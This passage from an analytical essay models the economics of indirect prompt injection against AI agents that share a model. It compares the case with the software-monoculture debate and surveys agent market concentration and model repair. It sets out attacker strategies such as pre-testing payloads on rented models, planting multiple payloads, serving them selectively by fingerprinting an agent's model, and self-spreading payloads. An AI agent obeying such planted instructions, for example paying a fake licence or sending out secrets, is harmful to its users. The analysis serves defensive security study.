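A hijacked agent is less dependable than a model that the criminal runs, because it keeps its safety training and its harness may block the search. In the 2025 Nx attack, the malicious code made a generic request of this kind, asking AI tools on victims' machines to list sensitive files, but the tools turned up few valid secrets. Newer agents may search better. But the agent must still search, judge what is valuable and send it out, and each of these steps can fail, whereas paying $3 may take only one step.

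The attacker also has to turn the stolen information into money. Herley notes in the later paper that stealing bank passwords is easier than profiting from them, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers. Criminals need "money mules", people who receive stolen money and pass it on in a form that the bank can't recover, and each mule is useful only once or twice. A language model can sort stolen passwords, but it doesn't supply mules. An agent that can send cryptocurrency removes the need for them, since nobody can reverse the transfer. In that respect, the crude $3 request differs more from older fraud than a clever search for secrets would.

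Herley also warns mass attackers that they are easy to notice, because anything that reaches millions of people also reaches defenders and rival criminals. This still applies to a planted page, and Zscaler did find the $3 licence. Thousands of identical payments to one wallet would also be easy to connect. If agents instead sent out a different secret from each victim, the losses would have little in common, and investigators could take much longer to trace them to the same page.

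## How a shared model changes the expected yield

The attacker behind the fake $3 licence needs many agents to read the page, be able to pay, and obey. Agents that run on the same model tend to obey or refuse the same texts. This can greatly increase the expected yield for an attacker who tests many texts and plants the best, but on average it makes no difference to one who plants the first text that comes to mind.

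### A formula for the yield

For one planted payload:

expected net yield = N × a × v × Σ(s_m × q_m) − C

N is the payload's exposure, or number of reads, and a is the share of the agents reading it that have the tools and permissions to carry out its instructions. The attacker's gain from each success is v. For each model m, s_m is the model's share of the reads, and q_m is the payload's success rate on that model per read by an agent able to act. Σ adds up the products s_m q_m for all the models, which gives the average success rate. C is the attacker's cost of writing, testing and planting the payload.

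Every input in this example is invented except the $3 price. If the page costs $100 to set up, 1% of the agents that read it can pay, and 1% of those obey, then an average read earns 0.01 × 0.01 × $3, or 0.03 cents. The attacker breaks even after about 333,000 reads.

Few planted pages are likely to get the 333,000 reads needed to break even. If a million agents each opened 100 random pages a day, it would take nearly 14 months for all the affected pages in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* combined to get that many reads. A page that ranks well for a common search could reach that number much sooner. The attacker could also target agents that are more likely to be able to pay. If 10% of them could, breaking even would take only 33,000 reads.

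The formula can be misleading because it uses the same a for every model. Suppose half the reads come from agents that can pay but run on a model that never obeys, and the other half come from agents that can't pay but run on a model that would always obey. On average, 50% of reads come from agents that can pay and 50% from agents that would obey, so the formula predicts a payment in a quarter of the reads, but no agent would pay. Using a separate a for each model fixes this.

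The number of agents that read a payload may also depend on how often it works. If a victim's complaint gets the page taken down after the hundredth theft, the attacker collects $300 whether the payload works in 1% of reads or 40%. A higher success rate would only get the page taken down sooner. A shared model therefore matters most for payloads that victims don't notice or can't trace.

### An untested payload

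Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that each payload has a 5% chance of working on any given model. If it works, the model obeys it in 40% of reads, and otherwise the model never obeys it. In the first case to compare, every agent runs on the same model. In the second, ten models each account for 10% of the reads, and a payload's success on one model is independent of its success on the others.

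An untested payload has the same expected success rate, 5% × 40%, or 2%, whether its readers all share one model or are split evenly among ten. With ten models, each one that obeys the payload contributes a tenth as many successes, but there are ten models that might obey it instead of one.

Success rates vary much more between payloads in the one-model world, where 95% of payloads achieve nothing and 5% succeed in 40% of reads. In the ten-model world, 60% achieve nothing, about 32% work on exactly one model and so succeed in 4% of reads, about 7% work on two, and about 1% work on three or more. The standard deviation of the success rate is 8.7 percentage points with one model and 2.8 with ten.

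Suppose agents read an untested payload 100,000 times and, as before, 1% of them can pay $3. The attacker earns $60 on average, too little to cover a cost of $100, whether the agents share one model or use ten. With one model, the attacker has a 1-in-20 chance of earning $1,200. With ten, the attacker has a 40% chance of earning at least $120 but almost no chance of earning $1,200.

The victims' average loss is also the same, but variation in the total matters to anyone who bears many of the losses. An insurer covering all these agents would need much larger reserves if they shared one model, because the claims would arrive at the same time.

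### The best of 50

An attacker who can rent the same models the victims use can test payloads before planting them. For example, the attacker could write 50 candidates, test them all, and plant the one that works on the most models.

With one model, the chance that all 50 candidates fail is 0.95^50, or 7.7%. The chance that at least one works is 92.3%, and the expected success rate of the planted payload is 92.3% × 40%, or about 37%.

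With ten models, at least one of the 50 candidates will almost certainly work on some model, but each model accounts for only a tenth of the readers. To reach more of them, the attacker needs a text that works on several models, and such texts are rare. If each candidate has a chance p of working on at least k models, the chance that at least one of the 50 does is 1 − (1 − p)^50.

| Works on at least | Chance for one candidate | Chance for the best of 50 |
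|---|---|---|
| 1 model | 40.1% | over 99.9% |
| 2 models | 8.6% | 98.9% |
| 3 models | 1.2% | 43.9% |
| 4 models | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 models | 0.006% | 0.3% |

The last column adds up to about 2.5, which is the expected number of models on which the best candidate works. The sum counts a candidate that works on three models three times, once in each of the top three rows. Each model has 10% of the reads, and a candidate that works on a model succeeds in 40% of that model's reads, so the expected success rate is 2.5 × 10% × 40%, or about 10%.

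Testing thus raises the success rate from 2% to 37% in the one-model world, but only from 2% to 10% in the ten-model world. The wide variation in results makes an untested payload risky, but it helps an attacker who can test, because they can discard the payloads that fail and keep the rare one that succeeds.

The number of models can decide whether the attack is worth attempting. With the earlier figures for cost, price and the share of agents able to pay, the attacker breaks even after about 9,000 reads with one model and 34,000 with ten. If the page gets 20,000 reads, the attacker would make a profit of about $120 with one model and lose about $40 with ten.

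Most of the protection comes from the first few models, as the same calculation for other numbers of equally common models shows.

| Models | Untested payloads that achieve nothing | Standard deviation of their success rate | Expected success rate of the best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 8.7 points | 36.9% |
| 2 | 90% | 6.2 points | 22.2% |
| 3 | 86% | 5.0 points | 17.5% |
| 5 | 77% | 3.9 points | 13.9% |
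| 10 | 60% | 2.8 points | 9.9% |

The expected success rate depends on how evenly reads are divided among models, as well as on the number of models. With four equally common models, the best of 50 has an expected success rate of 15%. If one of the four has 70% of the reads and the others have 10% each, the rate rises to 27%, because the attacker can concentrate mainly on the most common model. Real agents are also unevenly divided among models.

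Testing takes more runs with ten models. A payload that works in 40% of reads fails five times in a row about 8% of the time, so the attacker has to try each candidate repeatedly. At five tries each, 50 candidates take 250 runs on one model and 2,500 on ten. Testing more candidates doesn't make up the difference. The best of 500 has an expected success rate of 14% with ten models, compared with 40% with one.

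### Three ways around diversity

The gap between 37% and 10% depends on the models failing independently and on every reader receiving the same single payload. An attacker may be able to avoid both conditions.

If every payload that worked on one model also worked on the other nine, the ten models would behave like one and the attacker's expected success rate would again be 37%. Even a few such payloads raise the rate considerably. Suppose one payload in a hundred works on all ten models, and the rest work on each model independently, at a rate that keeps the overall chance per model at 5%. The best of 50 payloads then has an expected success rate of about 21% across the ten models. In the Gray Swan competition, payloads that had succeeded against the most resistant model often worked on others, so some transfer is realistic.

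The attacker can also put several payloads on one page. With 50 candidates, each of the ten models has a 92.3% chance of obeying at least one. By planting up to ten payloads, one for each model, the attacker gets back to 37%, provided the payloads don't interfere with one another. Attackers have used this approach in ordinary malware. Nimda, a 2001 computer worm, could spread through any of five different flaws (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, *CyberInsecurity*, 2003).

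Payloads probably interfere with one another. If they didn't, the attacker could skip the tests and plant all 50, and each read would have a 64% chance of success whether or not the agents shared a model. That is better than careful selection achieves. But a page full of different orders to AI systems would be easier for a model, a filter or a human visitor to recognise as an attack.

Selective serving avoids this problem because the server identifies each reader's model and sends only the payload that works on it. With perfect identification, the expected success rate is again 37%. A misidentified reader receives a payload chosen for another model, which succeeds in 2% of reads, the same rate as an untested payload. If the server identifies 60% of readers correctly, the overall success rate is 0.6 × 37% + 0.4 × 2%, or about 23%. To beat the best single payload, the server needs to identify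 only about 23% of readers correctly.

A server is more likely to recognise an agent's harness than its model. Kang and colleagues' classifier, for example, could tell apart agents that ran on the same model. The attacker would still have to find out which model each product uses, and some products let their users choose. Rules meant to make agents more accountable could help the attacker. Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues warn in *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper on the preprint site SSRN, that if agents had to disclose their identity, websites could use it to serve them tailored payloads.

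### The software monoculture debate

Security researchers had a similar argument in the 2000s about software monocultures, in which nearly all computers run the same software, such as one operating system. According to Geer and colleagues, Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They argued that worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread fast because the worms "did not have to guess much about the target computers". Spare machines protect against random faults, but they don't help against an attack on a flaw they all share. Geer and colleagues therefore compared computer users to farmers, who plant more than one crop so that a single blight can't destroy everything.

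The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had urged regulators to act against Microsoft, published the report. But the association and the authors said they had reached their conclusions independently. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security consultancy @Stake after the report came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

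Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should have more than 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government, and claimed that this would "moot monoculture risk". In the invented example, the equivalent is two equally common models, and the best of 50 injections still succeeds in 22% of reads. The limit would help a good deal but wouldn't remove the attacker's advantage.

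Bradner (2004) wrote that an organisation would have only about 10% of its computers at risk from one flaw if they ran ten operating systems with no shared code, but he thought it would be next to impossible to find more than three alternatives. He called the talk of monocultures "accurate but irrelevant". His 10% figure assumes that an attack works on exactly one system. An attacker who chooses the best of many candidate attacks can do better, because that attack may work on several systems.

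Schneier, who co-wrote the report, still thought that monocultures were dangerous when he wrote *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), but he listed three flaws in the argument against them. One was that real diversity comes from hundreds of varieties, as with South American potatoes, so two operating systems are "little better than one". The example doesn't support this, because adding a second model lowers the success rate of the best of 50 from 37% to 22%, which is more than half of the improvement that ten models bring. But the calculation assumes that the two models fail independently. If companies train their models on similar data with similar methods, adding a second model may help much less.

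Schneier is more convincing when he argues that diversity can make a network less secure, because an attacker may need to break into only one component. For example, a company's agents might all have access to the same customer database. An untested payload has a 5% chance of working on any of them if they run on one model, but a 40% chance of working on at least one if they run on ten. A single hijacked agent could leak the whole database, so the attacker's yield doesn't depend on how many agents obey. The yield formula doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each success is worth another v.

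He also objected that computers with the same software are less alike than identical potatoes. The Storm worm infected 1 to 10 million computers out of more than a billion potential victims, at most about 1%. The rest were behind different firewalls, had updated antivirus software or were configured differently. Differences between harnesses can similarly protect some agents that share a model. If the winning payload worked in only half the harnesses, the success rates would fall to about 18% with one model and 5% with ten, but the shared model would still give the attacker the same relative advantage.

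That advantage shrinks if different payloads suit different harnesses. In the extreme case, ten equally common harnesses could protect agents on a single model as well as ten independent models would. Each m in the formula must then represent a group of agents that fail together, whether because of their model, harness or both. Some differences between harnesses may have little effect. For example, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports very small differences in attack success between three ways of presenting a web page to an agent.

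### The price of being different

Diversity also costs money. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003), a published exchange about the monoculture report, Dave Aucsmith points out that companies standardise their computers to save on buying, running and maintaining them. An airline doesn't buy as many types of aircraft as possible, even though doing so could keep one design defect from grounding its whole fleet. He would rather diversify defences, such as firewalls and antivirus software, and keep the rest standard.

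Schneier adds that uniformity can improve security. A single system that experts have secured is safer than two systems run by administrators who know neither well. The same may be true of agents. A small company that splits its work among three models has to learn the weaknesses of all three, and its staff may take less care with the permissions of each.

The US Air Force faced this choice in 2007, when it planned to install virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, ran a workshop on the risks. Schneider's report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), advised the Air Force to go ahead. It distinguishes attacks that exploit configuration mistakes from attacks that exploit flaws in the software itself. A monoculture makes configuration mistakes rarer,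 because experts can prepare one configuration for everyone, but it allows a software flaw to affect every machine.

The participants believed that configuration attacks were more common, but the organisers had no data to confirm it. They also expected attackers to move on to software flaws once configurations were secure, so the report recommended artificial diversity, which means making small random changes to each copy of a program, such as where it stores data in memory. An attack written for one copy will then usually crash another instead of taking it over. Microsoft was already adding such a feature to Windows Vista, and Geer told eWeek that this gave him a sense of "total vindication". *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) concluded that a monoculture with automated diversity is a sensible defence.

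For agents, excessive permissions are comparable to a configuration mistake, and a model's tendency to obey planted text to a software flaw. A carefully designed standard harness could therefore reduce the share of agents able to do damage (a), even as a shared model increased the success rate of a tested payload. In the formula, halving a fully offsets a doubling of the average success rate.

Randomness in a language model's output makes the outcome of each read uncertain, but it doesn't have the same effect as artificial diversity. A payload that works 40% of the time on one copy of a model will also work 40% of the time on another copy under the same conditions, so over thousands of reads, the attacker can count on a success rate close to 40%.

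### Which model attackers will prefer

A model's appeal to attackers depends on its defences as well as its popularity. In *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, O'Donnell (2008) used game theory to predict when criminals would start writing malware for Macs. He compared the size of each group of victims with the strength of its defences. If antivirus software stops 80% of attacks on PCs, Macs become an attractive target once they reach about 16% of the market, according to Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious*.

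The threshold is the market share at which an attack on Macs reaches as many computers as an attack on PCs, assuming that Macs have no defences. If Macs have a share x of the market, an attack on them reaches x of all computers, and an attack on PCs reaches 20% of the remaining 1 − x. The two are equal when x is 0.2 / 1.2, or 16.7%. Better protection for the majority makes the minority a more attractive target. With antivirus software that stops 93% of attacks on PCs, the threshold falls to 6.5%, the figure that MacSurfer gives.

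By February 2011, Macs accounted for between 11.7% and 17.6% of visitors to popular websites in the United States, Canada and several European countries (Engadget, 2011). O'Donnell, commenting on new Mac malware, thought that criminals were beginning to test the market. The timing fits his prediction but only weakly confirms it, since the share was already well above the lower threshold. He also admits that the model is oversimplified. Among other things, it leaves out the cost of switching targets.

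For language models, the corresponding comparison is between the products s_m × q_m. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude Opus 4.5 accounted for 80% of the reads of a planted page and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 10%. If attacks succeeded against them at the rates seen in the Gray Swan competition, 0.5% and 8.5%, they would succeed through Opus in 0.40% of all reads and through Gemini in 0.85%. The less common model would give the attacker about twice as many successes, so market share alone can't show which agents face the greatest danger.

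When O'Donnell wrote, Mac and Windows viruses were separate programs, so an attacker had to choose which to write. A payload in plain English needs no conversion to run on another model, and one page can contain payloads for several. Agents on less common models are therefore less safe than minority platforms are in O'Donnell's analysis, because an attack on the majority may reach them with no extra work.

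The users of a popular product also affect one another's risk. Freedom to Tinker's *Monoculture* (2004) calls the extra danger of using a common product the "monoculture penalty". Each new buyer makes the product a slightly better target, which raises the penalty for everyone else. Buyers consider their own penalty but have no reason to consider this effect on others, so too many of them may choose the same product. The post says a monoculture could still be worthwhile if the benefits of compatibility are large enough.

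Compatibility probably matters less for language models than it did for operating systems. Two people need compatible software to exchange complex files, but an agent can read an email written by an agent on another model. A company choosing the most capable or cheapest model still has no reason to consider how its choice affects strangers' agents.

### When a payload copies itself

Freedom to Tinker gives two reasons why common products suffer more from malware. Attackers prefer large targets, and a worm spreads faster when the next computer it reaches is likely to run the same software. Only the first reason applies to an ordinary planted page, because it doesn't spread. Both apply to a self-copying payload, such as the CopyPasta licence that HiddenLayer demonstrated.

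A shared model can determine whether an attack spreads or dies out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each hijacked agent leaves copies of the payload that four other agents read. If the agents share a model and the payload works in 40% of reads, each hijacking causes 1.6 more on average. Starting from one hijacked agent, the tenth round adds about 110 more. If the agents use ten different models and the payload works in 10% of reads, each hijacking causes 0.4 more on average. The attack soon dies out, and each agent hijacked at the start leads to fewer than one further hijacking on average.

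This calculation assumes that the four readers are a random mix of all agents. If people who use the same model also tend to share code, a copy will more often reach another vulnerable agent. The attack could then keep growing among users of the two or three models it works on, without harming anyone else. The number of susceptible agents also falls as the attack spreads, so growth can't continue at the initial rate.

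Franklin and colleagues cite an experiment with a comparable result. Researchers put a specially designed image in the memory of one agent in a simulated population, and it spread through encounters between pairs of agents until almost all of them ignored their safety training. Because the image passed directly between agents, it could spread much more easily than a payload that stays in a repository until another agent reads it.

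### When agents act at once

The losses from most thefts by planted payload add up. A thousand agents that each pay $3 lose a thousand times as much as one, whether they pay on the same day or over a year. Some other harms occur only when many agents act together, and Franklin and colleagues call attacks that cause them "systemic traps". For example, a fake news headline could make trading agents sell the same shares at the same time, or a valuable data source could attract so many agents that its server crashes. Franklin and colleagues think similar training and shared base models make such correlated reactions more likely.

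In these cases, a shared model can increase the expected damage even if the attacker tests nothing. In the invented example, a payload has a 5% chance of working on a model, and if it does, it works in 40% of reads. Suppose that all the agents read the payload in the same hour and can act, and that a service fails if more than 20% of them obey. With one model, an untested payload has a 5% chance of bringing the service down. With ten models, it would have to work on at least six, which has a chance of about one in 360,000. The average number of agents that obey is the same with one model or ten.

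Diversity instead makes a fragile service more likely to fail. If the service fails as soon as 3% of the agents act together, it takes only one model out of ten following the injection to cause a failure. The chance of failure is then 40% with ten models and still 5% with one. A shared model is therefore more dangerous than a mix of models when the system can absorb a small disturbance but not a large one.

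Timing also protects against this kind of attack. Agents read an ordinary planted page over weeks or months, as users send them there, so even if thousands of agents follow the injected instructions, they may never act in the same minute. An attacker who wants many agents to act at once needs a source that they check constantly, such as a news feed or a price index.

The evidence for systemic traps is thinner than the evidence for ordinary injections. Franklin and colleagues describe these traps as a more theoretical danger and expect them to become real as more agents trade and negotiate with one another. Franklin sounded more certain on X, where he wrote that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type had a documented proof of concept, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI*. The paper claims only preliminary evidence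 for systemic traps, much of it from older systems. Its main historical case is the 2010 "Flash Crash" in the US stock market, in which one large automated sell order set off a chain of reactions among trading programs. Those programs were not language models, and nobody had planted an instruction for them.

Using a mix of models may not help much when agents crowd together because they all want the same thing. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), agents repeatedly decided, without consulting one another, whether to request a unit from a system with limited capacity. They often managed the system worse than if they had flipped coins, and the more capable agents overloaded it more often. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) found that mixing models can make the outcome worse when agents compete for scarce resources.

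Neither study involved a planted payload, so they don't show how easily an attacker could cause such an overload. But an attacker who advertised a fake bargain wouldn't need to exploit a weakness in one model, because any agent looking for a low price would have a reason to respond.

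## How concentrated agents are on a few models

Real agents are more concentrated than in the invented world with ten models and less concentrated than in the one with a single model. To be more exact, we would need each model's share of page reads by agents that can act, and nobody publishes that figure. The available counts cover products, web requests, tokens, spending or users, and the leading company differs from one count to another.

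### The effective number of models

Suppose four models account for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of reads. A common measure of concentration is the sum of the squared shares, which here is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. This is also the chance that two randomly chosen reads involve the same model. Its inverse, about 3.3, is called the effective number of models, because 3.3 equally common models would give the same chance.

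An attacker whose payload works on only one model cares more about the largest share, here 40%. That share can grow even when the effective number of models indicates less concentration. If one model had 50% of reads and ten others had 5% each, the effective number would rise to 3.6, but the largest share would also rise, from 40% to 50%.

### Three families behind most products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. Nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini model families. The main exceptions were Chinese products, whose developers run their own models. Staufer warns in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that a decline in one model's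 safety could affect hundreds of agents.

The Index counts products, so an agent with a million users has the same weight as one with a thousand. It leaves out agents that only write code and agents that companies use only internally. Grouping models by family also makes agents look more alike than they are. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra belong to the same family, but only Luna carried out any of the GitHub attacks in Nakibly and Babo's tests.

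### Which agents open web pages

The closest measure to page reads by agents that can act comes from HUMAN Security, a company that sells protection against bots. It counts agents' requests to its customers' sites and apps, such as loading a page or running a search, and excludes crawlers. The April and August figures below come from HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) and an earlier report by the company, and the October figures come from Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*. The bottom row applies the formula above to companies instead of models.

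| Company behind the agent | April 2026 | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 48.1% | 40.7% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI | 29.9% | 31.2% | 29.9% |
| Anthropic | 17.3% | 22.0% | 3.5% |
| Meta | not yet launched | not yet launched | 59.0% |
| Others | 4.7% | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Effective number of companies | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September, and within two months Muse was sending most of the requests. Perplexity's browser, Comet, lost its lead mainly because total requests grew about eightfold between August and October, while its own fell by only about 30%. An attacker with a payload for Comet would have kept most of their targets but missed more than 96% of all requests.

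The security company DataDome found that ChatGPT's cloud browser sent the most agentic browser requests in September, with Muse at 33%, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). But in HUMAN's count for the same month, Muse ranked first with about 40%. Each company sees only its own customers' sites, and about 60% of the requests in HUMAN's October count went to online shops.

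The ranking can change this quickly partly because there are still few such agents. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, found that agents browsing for a person made up 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors in 30 days, or roughly 20,000. Detection services like his may miss some, because Staufer and colleagues found that 6 of the 30 agents they studied present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Web traffic also doesn't include what a coding agent reads in a repository already on the user's machine.

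Larger figures for "AI agent traffic" often count mostly crawlers. DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion requests in the third quarter of 2026, an average of over 8 billion a month, and attributes 49.7% of this traffic to two Meta crawlers. Agentic browsers made only 58.2 million requests in September. Crawlers can expose assistants to a payload, but they can't make a payment or send an email themselves.

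### Tokens, spending and users

OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many companies' models, so it can rank models by the tokens they process. In its *AI Model Rankings* (2026), with data through 15 September, GPT-5.6 Luna came first with 17.4 trillion tokens in a week, followed by Tencent's Hy4 preview with 13.6 trillion and a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash with 11.5 trillion. Luna processed 21% of the top ten's tokens, and the effective number of models in the top ten is 7.6. Grouping the ten models by developer lowers the effective number to 5.1 and puts DeepSeek first with 28% of the tokens.

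Eight of the ten models came from companies other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and none was a Claude model. OpenRouter's data excludes requests sent directly to a model's developer, including those from the developer's own products, which may explain the apparent contradiction with the Index. OpenRouter's customers also seem to choose largely on price. CodeSOTA (2026) notes that expensive models account for most of the spending on OpenRouter but not most of the tokens. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of page reads, since one long coding session can use as many tokens as hundreds of short searches.

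In CodeSOTA's April snapshot, 27 of 30 apps used the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus, which is a more direct sign of sharing. The figure doesn't show how much each app relied on the model, and by September no Qwen model was in OpenRouter's top ten.

Survey results also differ on which provider leads among companies. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic first in mid-2025 with 32% of companies' production use, ahead of OpenAI with 25% and Google with 20%. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by the investment firm a16z, gives OpenAI about 56% of spending. Both could be right, since one measured use and the other measured spending. The a16z survey covered only 100 chief information officers at very large companies, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Many companies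 also use more than one provider. In a separate panel that a16z cites, about 85% of companies used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic, so at least 40% used both.

ChatGPT is by far the most widely used assistant among the general public. In July 2026, 60% of the visits that AI assistants sent to websites came from ChatGPT, compared with 14% from Gemini and 10% from Claude, according to Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*. These visits are mostly people following links, so they indicate how many people use an assistant but not how often it reads pages or acts for them.

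### What product names hide

Two products with different names may run on the same model. According to Staufer and colleagues, only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Chinese developers ran their own models at the end of 2025, so Comet probably relied on another company's. If Comet had used only GPT models in August, agents on GPT would have sent about 72% of the requests in HUMAN's count, and the effective number of companies would have fallen from 3.2 to 1.8. If it had used only Claude, agents on Claude would have sent about 63%. Comet may well have used several models, in which case both shares would have been lower than these figures.

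One product can also use several models. Nine of the 30 agents in the Index let users choose among different companies' models, and HubSpot's Breeze automatically selects one of OpenAI's. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that routing, which sends easier tasks to cheaper models, is becoming a standard feature in products such as the coding assistant Cursor. Requests for one model may also go to another. OpenRouter lists Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as its "fallback", which suggests that Opus handles some of the requests.

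Routing makes the agents within one product less alike, but it can make different products more alike if they send easy tasks, perhaps including summarising web pages, to the same cheap model. A harness might also have a cheap helper model read every page and pass a summary to a stronger model. A payload would then have to work on the helper, or survive in the summary and work on the stronger model. Two assistants that advertise different models could share a helper, which a count of products wouldn't show.

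Agents that appear to share a model may run different versions of it, because some still use older ones. OpenRouter's top ten included three versions of DeepSeek's Flash model, and the oldest, from April, still processed 18% of the three versions' combined tokens. Resistance to prompt injection can differ between versions, as it did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in Yang and colleagues' tests.

Companies can also download an open-weight model, train it further on their own examples and give it a new name. This fine-tuning may leave most of the model's weaknesses in place, or it may remove some and add others. Tunguz (2026) calculates that open-weight models generated 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens in his comparison of open and closed models. A fine-tuned copy that a company runs on its own servers doesn't appear in OpenRouter's ranking.

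### Whether different models fail together

Even an exact count of models would overstate diversity if different models tended to obey the same payloads. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied a related question, whether models make the same mistakes. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong.

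When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong answers, they agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm, after allowing for differences in accuracy. On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than the company. The researchers estimate that when two models of average accuracy from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate. Choosing the best models from two companies may therefore add less diversity than it seems to.

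Models from different companies may be related in ways that aren't public. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. That level of agreement would be hard to explain unless one model derives from the other or they have a common origin. If so, a payload that worked on one would probably work on the other.

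The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms each picked a quarter at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly selected model, about 20% got none. Some of the rejected résumés were probably poor, so the models' agreement isn't all error, but it shows that 20 models can behave very differently from 20 independent judges.

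Shared mistakes are only indirect evidence about injections. Models may give the same wrong answer to a question because that answer is especially plausible, perhaps reflecting a misconception common in the text they all learned from. Whether a model follows a payload probably depends more on how it was trained to treat instructions in outside text, which varies between developers. The models tested are also old, and the newest in the résumé test included GPT-4o mini and a Claude model from October 2024.

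The agreement rate also doesn't measure how likely a second model is to fail when the first one has, which is what an attacker needs to know. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, independently of each other. Both will be wrong on 1% of questions, and if each question has one tempting wrong answer, they may give the same answer all of those times. Their agreement rate would then be 100%, even though an error by one doesn't make an error by the other any more likely.

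The Gray Swan reruns are better evidence because they tested real injections on more than one model. Attacks transferred better from the most resistant model to weaker ones than the other way round. An agreement rate can't capture this difference because it is the same in both directions. An attack that beats the most resistant model can therefore work on several others almost as if they were the same model, even if the models look independent when an attack has beaten only the weakest.

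## Repair, containment and diversity

If a provider makes its hosted model more resistant to a payload, every agent that uses the updated version benefits, including those whose owners have never heard of the attack.

### How a provider repairs a model

A repair starts when someone finds the attack, on a live page or in a test. Google catalogues new attacks on its Workspace assistant through internal and external programmes, including teams that simulate real attackers. OpenAI has automated part of the search. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained through self-play, in which models compete with one another. OpenAI uses the attacking model to find weaknesses that it can fix before releasing a model more widely.

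The provider then needs many variants of the attack, because a model trained on one payload might learn to ignore only that wording. Google DeepMind used an automated attacker to write injections that sought sensitive information in realistic scenarios. It then trained Gemini to ignore the injected instruction and answer the user's original request, according to IT Brief New Zealand. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* explains that Google keeps running adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defences, against past, current and future versions of the model.

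Training takes time, so the provider may add a filter first. Google uses classifiers to look for injections in the content Gemini reads, and it removes suspicious links. Once the new version of the model passes its tests, the provider installs it on its own servers. Products that call the model over the internet can then use it without any customer downloading a patch, whereas customers had to download patches for the Windows computers in the monoculture debate.

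Training can help a lot but still leave a serious weakness. The success rate of one adaptive attack in an email scenario fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, SecurityWeek reports. A new version can also be worse than the old one. In Anthropic's tests, attackers found a working injection against Claude Opus 4.8 within 100 attempts about 9.6% of the time, compared with 6.0% for Opus 4.7, according to the Opus 4.8 system card as quoted by the blog cozypet. When all agents move to a new version together, they all get its new weaknesses.

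### How repair limits the yield

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents able to carry out a payload's instructions read it 100 times a day. The provider notices the payload after 100 of its customers' agents have obeyed it, and then needs 14 days to repair the model. If all the agents run on one model that obeys in 40% of reads, the provider notices on the third day, and agents obey another 560 times before the repair is in place, for a total of 660.

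Suppose the agents are evenly divided among ten models from different providers, and the payload works on two of them. Agents on each of these two models read the payload 10 times a day and obey it 4 times, so each provider takes 25 days to notice. Agents on each model obey it 156 times before the repair, for a total of 312 across both models.

Without repair, the attacker would gain five times as much when all the agents share one model as when they are spread across ten, because the payload would succeed in 40% of reads instead of 8%. With repair, the attacker gains only about twice as much. If providers could repair a model as soon as they noticed an attack, the attacker would do better against ten models, with 200 successes instead of 100, because two providers would each have to discover the payload.

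The calculation assumes that somebody notices the attack. Users may never report a biased recommendation, in which case the provider won't know there is anything to repair and the shared model remains just as useful to the attacker.

### Agents that a repair doesn't reach

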